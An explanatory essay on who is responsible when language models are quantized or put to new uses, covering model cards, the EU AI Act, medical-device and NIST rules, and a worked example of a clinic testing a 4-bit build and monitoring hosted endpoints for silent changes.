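One answer is that the developer sets a model's purpose in its documentation. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng et al., 2025) advises developers to describe the intended use clearly and to list specific uses that would be inappropriate or harmful. If the developer has ruled out hiring decisions, the ranking is off-label. But if the terms of service allow any lawful business use, the ranking falls within the model's purpose even though nobody has tested it. A developer could widen the purpose by changing one sentence, without any new evidence.

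Another answer is that a model is only for the uses its developer tested. The ranking is then off-label even if the terms of service allow it, but so is almost everything else people do with a chat model, including drafting a thank-you letter. It is also often unclear how closely a test must match a use. For example, a test of finding facts in long documents covers part of reading a CV, but not judging who would do the job well.

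The law firm DLA Piper (2026) takes a third position, that the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose, because the user determines the specific use. On this view, ranking applicants becomes the model's purpose once the company decides to use it that way. This gives the decision to the party that knows most about the job, but that decision doesn't make the model good at ranking applicants.

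A model often takes on a new use without anyone declaring it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes a company that licenses a chat assistant for all its employees. Human resources staff still rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills and experience. The company now has something close to a hiring tool, though nobody there decided to introduce one.

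Whether test results still apply depends mainly on what the developer tested, regardless of what anyone has written about the model. But a missing test doesn't show who should have run it. Laws assign responsibility mainly according to what developers and deployers have stated and done.

### What model cards cover

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed the format in 2019, wanted it to include the model's intended uses and users, out-of-scope uses, and test results with the test conditions.

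On Hugging Face, the model card is a file called README. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) reports that 753,881 of the 2,305,649 models on the site in December 2025, or 33 per cent, had no README. The problem may be smaller among the models people use. In a sample of 100 models weighted towards popular ones, only 8 had no README.

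Those figures show only whether a file exists. A README can contain only installation instructions, so the share of models with a documented purpose must be lower than 67 per cent, perhaps much lower.

Quantized copies add a further problem because a person who publishes one can reuse the original's card. The description of intended use may still be suitable, but the test scores are the original's, and a reader may mistake them for the copy's. For example, Kaya rejected the GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B as a failed conversion, but the original's scores on its card would have made it look excellent.

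Comparing the model cards of many copies with those of their originals would show how often publishers carry scores over unchanged. A program could do much of this, because Hugging Face lets publishers record which model a copy came from. A good card for a build would also give the rounding method, the calibration texts, the measured bits per weight and any tests of the build itself. But model cards are only a custom, and a volunteer who omits all this information risks little more than complaints.

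### Purpose under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives legal force to documents that state a system's purpose. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include CV-sorting software for recruitment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, has most of these duties, and the deployer has fewer. The provider's duties include managing risks, keeping technical documentation, and ensuring that the system is accurate and that people can oversee it.

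The Act defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". Evidence of that purpose includes the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems must consider such misuse when they assess risks.

Article 25 moves the provider's duties to another company if that company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. CERRE applies the third condition to a company that licenses a chat system and builds a tool on it to filter applicants by their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the purpose, even though it has not modified the model.

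Under the Commission's draft guidelines, having a recruiter approve the shortlist would not affect whether the system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for an assessment, but another firm, Cuatrecasas, reports that the exemption does not cover any system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation. A ranked shortlist seems to be such an output. For the employees who only ask for summaries, CERRE considers it unclear whether their company becomes a provider.

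The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its developer presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. This is hard to reconcile with DLA Piper's position that the user, rather than the developer, defines the purpose.

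The rule about changing a system's purpose may not apply to the company that ranks applicants, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk. If the developer marketed its chat system for everything, the system may have been high-risk from the start, and on a literal reading the company did not make it high-risk. The company might still become a provider in another way, for example by selling the tool under its own name. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

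When a company takes over the provider's duties, the original developer must give it the information and technical access it needs, unless the developer has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If a developer rules out using its system for hiring, a company that does so anyway could therefore take on all the provider's duties without much of the knowledge needed to fulfil them. Another part of Article 25 requires component suppliers to help, without that exception, and CERRE finds it unclear which rule prevails. The Act also doesn't appear to require the company to tell the developer what it has done.

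None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Other parts of the Act already apply, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The company that ranks applicants today must still comply with laws on discrimination and data protection.

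### Is a quantized copy a new model?

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list quantization among the techniques a provider may use while developing a model. If the provider quantizes its own model, or has someone do it on its behalf, the result is still the same model. For example, when Alibaba publishes a 4-bit version of one of its Qwen models, that version is not a new model, though Alibaba has to keep its documentation up to date.

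If somebody else modifies the model, the Commission considers that person a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, its capabilities or the large-scale risks it poses to society. A rough indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The Commission does not mention quantization at this point in the guidelines, so readers have to work out how the indicator would apply to it.

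The Commission's approximation for training computation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Take a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a third of which is 2.4 × 10²³. GPTQ with 128 calibration passages of 2,048 tokens processes 262,144 tokens. Even if each of these took as much computation as a training token, the total would be about 1.3 × 10¹⁶, which is roughly 19 million times too small to reach the limit. Plain rounding involves no training at all.

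The indicator makes sense for further training, where more computation usually means a bigger change, but it is a poor guide to quantization, which can transform a model with very little computation. Alimaskina and colleagues' 2-bit build of Qwen3-8B, for instance, lost most of its ability in competition mathematics. Since the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, a regulator could argue that the person who published such a build is a provider. But that person would have to document only the modification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

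A volunteer who uploads an ordinary 4-bit copy of an open model probably has no duties under these rules. The original developer is responsible for the original model, and even its duty to give technical documentation to companies that build on the model may not apply, because the Act exempts many free and open-source models. The website that hosts the file doesn't seem to be responsible either. In the Commission's example, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's repository is the provider. Nobody, then, has to test the copy or describe how it differs from the original.

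For high-risk uses, the rules on systems partly fill this gap. From December 2027, a company that puts the volunteer's copy into a hiring tool and becomes the tool's provider will be responsible for the tool's accuracy, whichever build it contains. The volunteer's position is less clear. Suppliers are supposed to have a written agreement stating what information and help they will give, but someone who uploads a free file has usually signed no agreement with the companies that download it.

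The provider might also replace the original model with a quantized build after its tool has passed the required assessment. This change would be a "substantial modification", and require a new assessment, if the provider had not planned for it in the first assessment and it affected compliance with the high-risk rules. The Act gives no threshold, but CERRE proposes looking at whether a change significantly affects performance, bias or robustness. By those criteria, most 8-bit builds would probably count as routine updates, but a 3-bit build with many new stereotyped answers, like Rath and Maliakkal's build of Phi-3.5-mini, probably would not.

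A provider can reduce the uncertainty by including the builds it expects to use in the first assessment. The EU's general guide to product rules also allows a manufacturer to skip repeat tests on anything a modification does not affect. This helps less with quantization, because rounding changes nearly every weight and the provider would have to show which abilities had stayed the same.

Changing one system may affect others that rely on it. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how sensitive its alarms should be on the ward. A planned update makes the rating system more accurate for elderly patients. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse although nobody has altered it. A quantized build of the rating system could have the same effect, and it is unclear which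 system's supplier would be responsible.

### The contrast with medical devices

American medical-device law also begins with what the maker intends. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers a device's intended use from its labelling, its advertising and the maker's other conduct. A maker that promotes a device for a new purpose generally needs the FDA's permission. A doctor may still use a lawfully sold device for another purpose when treating a patient, and doesn't take on the maker's duties by doing so. The FDA doesn't treat a maker as intending that use merely because the maker knows about it.

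The AI Act is stricter with users than the rules on off-label use of medical devices. A company that turns a chat system into a hiring tool can take on the provider's duties, whereas a doctor who uses a device off-label answers mainly to her patient, her hospital and the rules of her profession. The medical rule depends on doctors' training, licences and the threat of malpractice claims. Recruiters generally have no equivalent, which is a good reason not to apply the same rule to them.

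Device law also deals more directly with changes by outsiders. Someone who alters a finished device so that its performance, safety specifications or intended use changes significantly is a "remanufacturer", with duties much like the original maker's. A firm that sold a quantized copy of the model inside an approved device could fall under this rule if the rounding changed the device's performance enough. Effect on performance is a better test for quantization than the amount of computation, but someone must still decide whether a build with the same accuracy as the original and 5 per cent of its answers flipped has changed significantly.

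The rule applies only to medical devices. A general chat model is normally not a medical device if its developer has not promoted it for diagnosis or treatment, so a volunteer who quantizes it has no duties under device law, even if some doctors then use the quantized copy.

### NIST's voluntary framework

In the United States, organisations outside such regulated fields can use the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023. An organisation that follows it documents what an AI system is for and where people will use it, records how far test results generalise beyond the conditions in which the system was developed, and monitors any pre-trained models it obtained from others. A company following the framework while using a third-party quantized model to rank applicants would therefore have to consider both the new use and the quantization.

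This advice is sensible and broad enough to cover a quantized copy without naming it, but it is optional. The framework places no duty on a volunteer who publishes the copy, and it does not limit how far the copy may differ from the original model.

It also leaves the organisation to check itself. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as mainly a tool for internal use and proposes that outside assessors examine AI systems instead. The method begins with a table that assigns each person involved a level of responsibility at each stage of a system's life. The assessors then interview those people and examine the data, models and test results. Kim and colleagues tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts, which provides early evidence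 that it is usable. It would be harder to apply to a build from an anonymous account, because there may be nobody to interview.

### Should developers or deployers carry the duty?

The case for holding deployers responsible is that they know how the model is used. A company ranking applicants knows what the job involves, how many candidates are suitable and what happens to those it rejects. A developer that sells access to thousands of customers can't know this, and CERRE points out that even a developer with few customers may see little of how they use its system. The deployer also chooses which build to run. If developers had to answer for every use, they might forbid many harmless ones or stop releasing open models.

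Developers, on the other hand, know the model. They have the training data, the full set of tests and the original model's answers. They can find a fault once instead of leaving thousands of customers to look for it separately, and many of those customers would not know how. Kim and colleagues note that many organisations lack the resources to design their own assurance process. There is also a fairness argument, since a developer that advertises its model for every task profits from uses it has not tested.

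CERRE warns that if the threshold for becoming a provider is too low, many ordinary users of chat systems will take on duties meant for manufacturers. The warning is reasonable, because giving an employee who summarises one CV the same duties as the maker of a recruitment system would mostly produce paperwork. However, Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series of papers in which the warning appears.

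Dividing responsibility seems better than giving all of it to one party. The developer can be responsible for describing what it tested and releasing enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and the deployer for showing that the model suits the task. A volunteer who publishes a quantized copy could reasonably be expected to record how they made it, which takes minutes, but not to test it for every use. That leaves the deployer to test the copy, since often only the deployer knows both which copy is running and what it is for.

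This division doesn't work when the deployer can't tell which copy is running. A company that uses a model over the internet never sees the weights, and the provider could switch to a lower precision to save money. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the lower-precision version would still be the same model. The provider would have to keep its documentation for customers up to date, but the Commission's FAQ lists the model's architecture and parameters among the contents and doesn't mention numerical precision. A customer that wants to know about such a change should therefore ask for a notice requirement in the contract.

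## How can a deployer check whether the original tests still apply?

A clinic wants software to sort its patients' messages so that a nurse reads the urgent ones first. It plans to run a 4-bit build of a general chat model on its own computer. The developer tested the 16-bit original on exam questions, programming and harmful requests. The clinic would therefore be changing both the use and the model. (The clinic and its figures are invented.)

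### List the differences

A clinic deploying a model first writes down what the developer tested and how the clinic will use the model. It then marks which differences between the two it can resolve without new data.

| | Developer's tests | Clinic's use | New data needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Exam answers, code, refusals | How soon a patient needs a reply | Yes, messages of known urgency |
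| Base rate | No comparable figure | About 3 urgent messages in 100 | Only a count from the clinic's records |
| Costs | Every wrong answer counts the same | A missed emergency is far worse than a false alarm | No, but the staff must agree |
| Users | Nobody acts on the answer | A receptionist and a nurse | Yes, a trial with both |
| Build | 16-bit original | 4-bit build | Yes, a comparison with the original |

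People who will use the system or be affected by it should help fill in the table. Kim and colleagues recommend that assessors consult leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities, and they cite research showing that existing tools often treat end-users as an afterthought. At the clinic, the receptionist may know that patients often mention chest pain in the last line of a request for a repeat prescription.

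### Agree on a pass rule

The clinic should set its pass criteria before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever it got. Two studies of quantized models set such criteria, but the criteria differ in how they handle uncertain results.

Ferrara fails a build if its rate of endorsing stereotypes rises by at least 3 percentage points and the 95 per cent interval for the rise lies above zero. A similar condition covers lost rebuttals. Kaya calls a build equivalent to its original only if the whole 90 per cent interval for the shift lies within 5 points of zero. A build given a very small test would usually pass Ferrara's rule, because the interval would be wide enough to include zero, but it would almost never pass Kaya's. One of Kaya's estimates, based on human labels, was a shift of 0.7 points with an interval from −9.1 to +10.7. That result gives no sign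 of harm, but it doesn't rule out a large change.

Kaya's approach suits the clinic better, since a mistake could hurt someone. The clinic settles on three conditions:

- The 95 per cent interval for the share of urgent messages the build catches must lie above 85 per cent.
- The build may flag at most 15 per cent of routine messages.
- The interval for the difference from the original must exclude a loss of more than 3 points in urgent messages caught.

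### Test the model alone

A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about 30 urgent ones. If the build caught 27 of them, or 90 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 74 to 97 per cent, which is too wide to be much use. If it caught 270 out of 300, the interval would run from 86 to 93 per cent. The clinic would have to label about 10,000 randomly sampled messages to find 300 urgent ones, so it instead takes 300 urgent and 700 routine messages from its records and adjusts for the true base rate afterwards.

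Besides the messages that staff marked as urgent at the time, the deployer needs to look for patients who went to hospital soon after sending a message that staff had treated as routine. Otherwise the test will leave out the emergencies that everyone missed. Two clinicians can then label each message without seeing the model's answer.

The clinic runs both the original and the 4-bit build on all 1,000 messages. If both do badly, the model is unsuited to the task and a more precise copy will not help. If only the 4-bit build does badly, rounding is the likely cause. If both do well, the clinic can move on to a trial with staff. It should also count refusals, because a chat model might refuse to sort a message about an overdose.

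Suppose the original catches 285 of the 300 urgent messages and the build catches 277, or 92 per cent, with an interval from 89 to 95. The build also flags 10 per cent of the routine messages, so it meets the first two conditions. In an ordinary batch of 1,000 messages, it would catch about 28 of the 30 urgent ones and raise 97 false alarms.

### Count the changes in each direction

To check the third condition, the clinic needs to know how many individual labels changed. This is a paired test, in which the original and the build get the same prompts with the same settings in the same software. Let b be the number of changes in one direction, c the number in the other and n the number of prompts. Then

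net shift = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

and the 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the shift.

For example, in Kaya's test of the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B on 400 harmful requests, 54 replies changed from compliance to non-compliance and 13 changed the other way. The net shift was 41/400, or 10.25 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.98 points and an interval of roughly 6 to 14 points. An exact McNemar test shows that if each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 would happen less than once in a million tries.

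Pairing greatly reduces the number of requests the test needs. If Kaya had given the two versions separate sets of 400 requests and got the same rates, the interval would have run from about 3.5 to 17 points. Kaya would have needed about three times as many requests to match the paired test's precision.

Testing an 8-bit build helps a deployer estimate how many label changes are noise. On the same 400 requests, Llama's 8-bit build complied 1.3 percentage points less often than the original, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.0. Because individual labels change even at 8 bits, the clinic should judge its 4-bit build by the net shift, unless it needs each decision to stay the same.

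In the clinic's test, the quantized build missed 14 urgent messages that the original model had caught and caught 6 that the original had missed. The net loss was 8 out of 300 messages, or 2.7 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.2. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the interval includes losses well above 3 points, so the build fails the third condition. The clinic can test more messages or try an 8-bit build.

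### How many prompts are enough?

If a share d of the answers changes, the number of prompts needed to detect a net shift of s is about

n = 7.85 × d / s²

The 7.85 comes from the usual choices of a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of the chosen size. If 10 per cent of answers change, detecting a 3-point shift takes about 870 prompts, and detecting a 1-point shift takes about 7,850. If 17 per cent change, as in Kaya's Llama test, detecting a 3-point shift takes nearly 1,500. A pilot with 100 or so prompts gives a rough value for d, the share of answers that change.

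Kaya's own study shows how testing on too few prompts can mislead. To check a method for imitating rounding errors, Kaya added the 4-bit build's exact errors to the weights of a 16-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B. On the first 150 prompts, compliance rose by only 0.7 points in this copy, compared with 4.7 in the real 4-bit build, which made the method look faulty. On all 562 prompts, the increases were 4.8 and 6.2 points, close enough to suggest that the method worked.

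The clinic could learn more from each test message by choosing ones the original model was unsure how to label. Hua and colleagues found that quantization mostly changes answers of this kind, so these messages would reveal a changed model sooner. They would also overstate how often labels change in ordinary use, so the clinic should report their results separately.

The deployer should also count label changes separately for groups of patients, such as those who write in another language. Small shifts are hard to detect in small groups. With 40 messages in Turkish and a tenth of the labels changing, the deployer could reliably detect only a shift of about 14 percentage points.

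### If the original is too large to run

The clinic needs the original model only long enough to process 1,000 messages. It could rent a larger computer for a day or ask a hospital to run the test, provided it first removes anything that identifies patients.

A deployer could also compare its model with an 8-bit build instead of the original. An 8-bit build takes about half the memory of the original, and most of those tested so far behave much like their originals. But the comparison would miss any change that had already occurred at 8 bits.

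A deployer could also use a hosted copy of the original as the reference. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compares the endpoints through which companies offer models over the internet. If a model's maker doesn't run its own service, the paper uses the closest available full-precision endpoint as the reference and marks the result as second-tier. This is a sensible compromise, but that endpoint may have faults of its own.

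Published scores are an even weaker reference because the clinic can't use them to compare answers item by item, though they can still reveal a serious fault. If the clinic has no reference, it can still use its labelled messages to test whether the build sorts messages correctly. But it can't assume that the developer's other results, such as those on refusals, apply to the build.

### Test it with the staff

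Once a build has passed, the clinic can run it for a few weeks without showing staff its output, as the Michigan hospital did with its deterioration score. Then the clinic can show staff the sorted list on randomly chosen days and compare how long urgent messages wait on days with and without the list.

The average wait alone could mislead. Suppose urgent messages now wait four hours on average. With sorting, the 277 in 300 that the build catches wait half an hour. The 23 it misses wait a day, because staff have learned to leave the "routine" pile until tomorrow. The average falls to 2.3 hours, even though one urgent message in 13 waits a day. The pass rule for the trial should also limit the longest waits. The clinic can plant a few invented emergencies in the routine pile to check whether anyone still reads it carefully.

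### When another company runs the model

If the clinic used a hosted model instead, it might not know which build it was using. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied hosted open models in late 2025, when 23 of the 29 providers in their sample offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the same model name, providers differed in speed, in the length of text they accepted and in how they reported errors. They conclude that evaluations should cover a particular provider's endpoint at a particular time. They didn't compare answer quality, but a shorter text limit alone could matter to the clinic if it cut off the end of a long message.

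Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check whether an endpoint serves the model it advertises. The tester sends the same prompts, several times each, to the endpoint and to a trusted copy. The replies vary because the models choose tokens with some randomness, so the test compares whole collections of replies. It counts the positions at which two replies have the same character and calculates

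distance = A + B − 2C

where A is the average match between two trusted replies, B the average match between two replies from the endpoint, and C the average match between one of each. If A is 30, B is 34 and C is 31, the distance is 2. The tester then shuffles all the replies into two random piles many times and checks how often the piles differ by as much.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test detected known changes, such as quantization, with a median power of 77.4 per cent. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024. The outputs of eleven endpoints differed from those of Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies, one of them Together AI, had disclosed a technique that could alter the output. All of Together AI's endpoints passed.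 Liang co-founded Together AI, but he did this work at Stanford. The researchers did not share their results with any of the companies before publication.

A failed test shows that the endpoint is different, but not that it is worse. The distance explained only 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences on a coding test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the same test to resellers that claim to provide well-known models, warns that a pass does not certify an endpoint, because the test covers only the prompts sampled.

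*Token Arena* also measured gaps in accuracy. Of 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120B, 13 ran it at 16 bits and 6 at 8 bits. On average, the 8-bit endpoints scored 5.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 9.0 points lower on the 2025 AIME problems. Across all 19, AIME scores ranged from 41.5 to 51.0, a gap of 9.5 points, although the paper's summary gives the gap as 12.5.

Kurtić and colleagues found almost no loss in controlled tests of 8-bit floating point, so these gaps are much larger than their results would suggest. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. The original is also an awkward baseline, because gpt-oss already had 4-bit expert weights when OpenAI released it. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the choice of endpoint matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of 8-bit rounding.

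### Quantization or something else?

Moonshot AI acknowledged in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that its Kimi K2 models performed inconsistently across providers. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, Moonshot's verifier sends a fixed set of prompts to a provider's endpoint and compares when and how the model calls tools there and on Moonshot's own service.

One of the largest known gaps came mostly from prompt formatting, not quantization. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. In a test of about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service made 1,286 valid tool calls, while the engineer's first attempt made 218. Most of the failures disappeared when the engineer bypassed vLLM's formatting and built the full prompt manually with the model's chat template, which arranges a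 conversation into the text the model reads.

vLLM had been leaving out the marker that tells the model its turn has begun. It had also turned empty messages into stray brackets in the prompt, and its parser had rejected valid calls whose labels departed slightly from the official format. After repairs to the template, the same model made about 1,000 valid calls. It also made more than 300 invalid ones, some of them to tools that the request did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with an extra component that vLLM lacked. Jang and colleagues saw the same symptom in a 4-bit build, so the symptom alone doesn't identify the cause.

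Wrong settings for how a model picks its tokens can also cause odd benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduces a later version of the verifier, attributes a significant portion of the odd scores reported by users to such settings. The new version therefore checks the settings before it runs any benchmark. It includes AIME problems because long answers expose damage from quantization and cache faults that short tests miss. Kimi also publishes its own service's scores as a reference, for example 98.4 on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts. The evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, which is practical for a provider but probably not for a clinic.

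A hosted model's replies to the same prompt can vary even when nothing is wrong. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a graphics chip gives identical results when it repeats the same multiplication on the same numbers. Hosted models vary mainly because the load on the server varies, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. In one test, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different replies, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. With software that does the arithmetic the same way whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

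*IMMACULATE* (2026) suggests a way to separate this noise from a real change. If the only errors are harmless numerical ones, a model's outputs should stay at a predictable distance from those of an ideal full-precision run, while aggressive quantization or a substituted model should move them noticeably further away. The clinic can apply the same idea by sending one message to the endpoint 20 times and measuring how much the replies differ from one another before comparing them with anything else.

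To isolate the effect of quantization, everything else has to stay the same. Kaya therefore compared the builds tested in llama.cpp with the original models running in llama.cpp, not in mlx-lm, the software used for the other builds. Switching the two original models from one program to the other changed compliance by 2.5 and 0.8 points. Neither change was significant, but 2.5 points is most of the clinic's 3-point allowance.

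### When to test again

A build stored on the clinic's own computer doesn't change by itself. The clinic should keep its 1,000 labelled messages and repeat the tests when it installs a new build, updates the software or rewrites the model's instructions. If the receptionist or nurse starts using the list differently, the clinic should repeat the staff trial instead.

Hosted models can change without notice. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. That is slightly less than one change per endpoint per year. Two of the providers they asked replied, but neither would give details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware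 or software, so a suspected change is a reason to repeat the full test. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

A later method, described by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), needs only the model's replies. It looks for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which the model gives the same token every time. In 23 days of daily checks, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had begun sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A clinic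 using that endpoint could also have learned of the change by reading the log, at no cost.

Monitoring the model will not reveal changes in the patients. To detect those, the clinic could check each month how the build had marked messages from patients who later went to hospital. It would learn more from this than from a random sample of messages marked routine, because at the rates above only about 1 in 400 of those would be an emergency that the build had missed.
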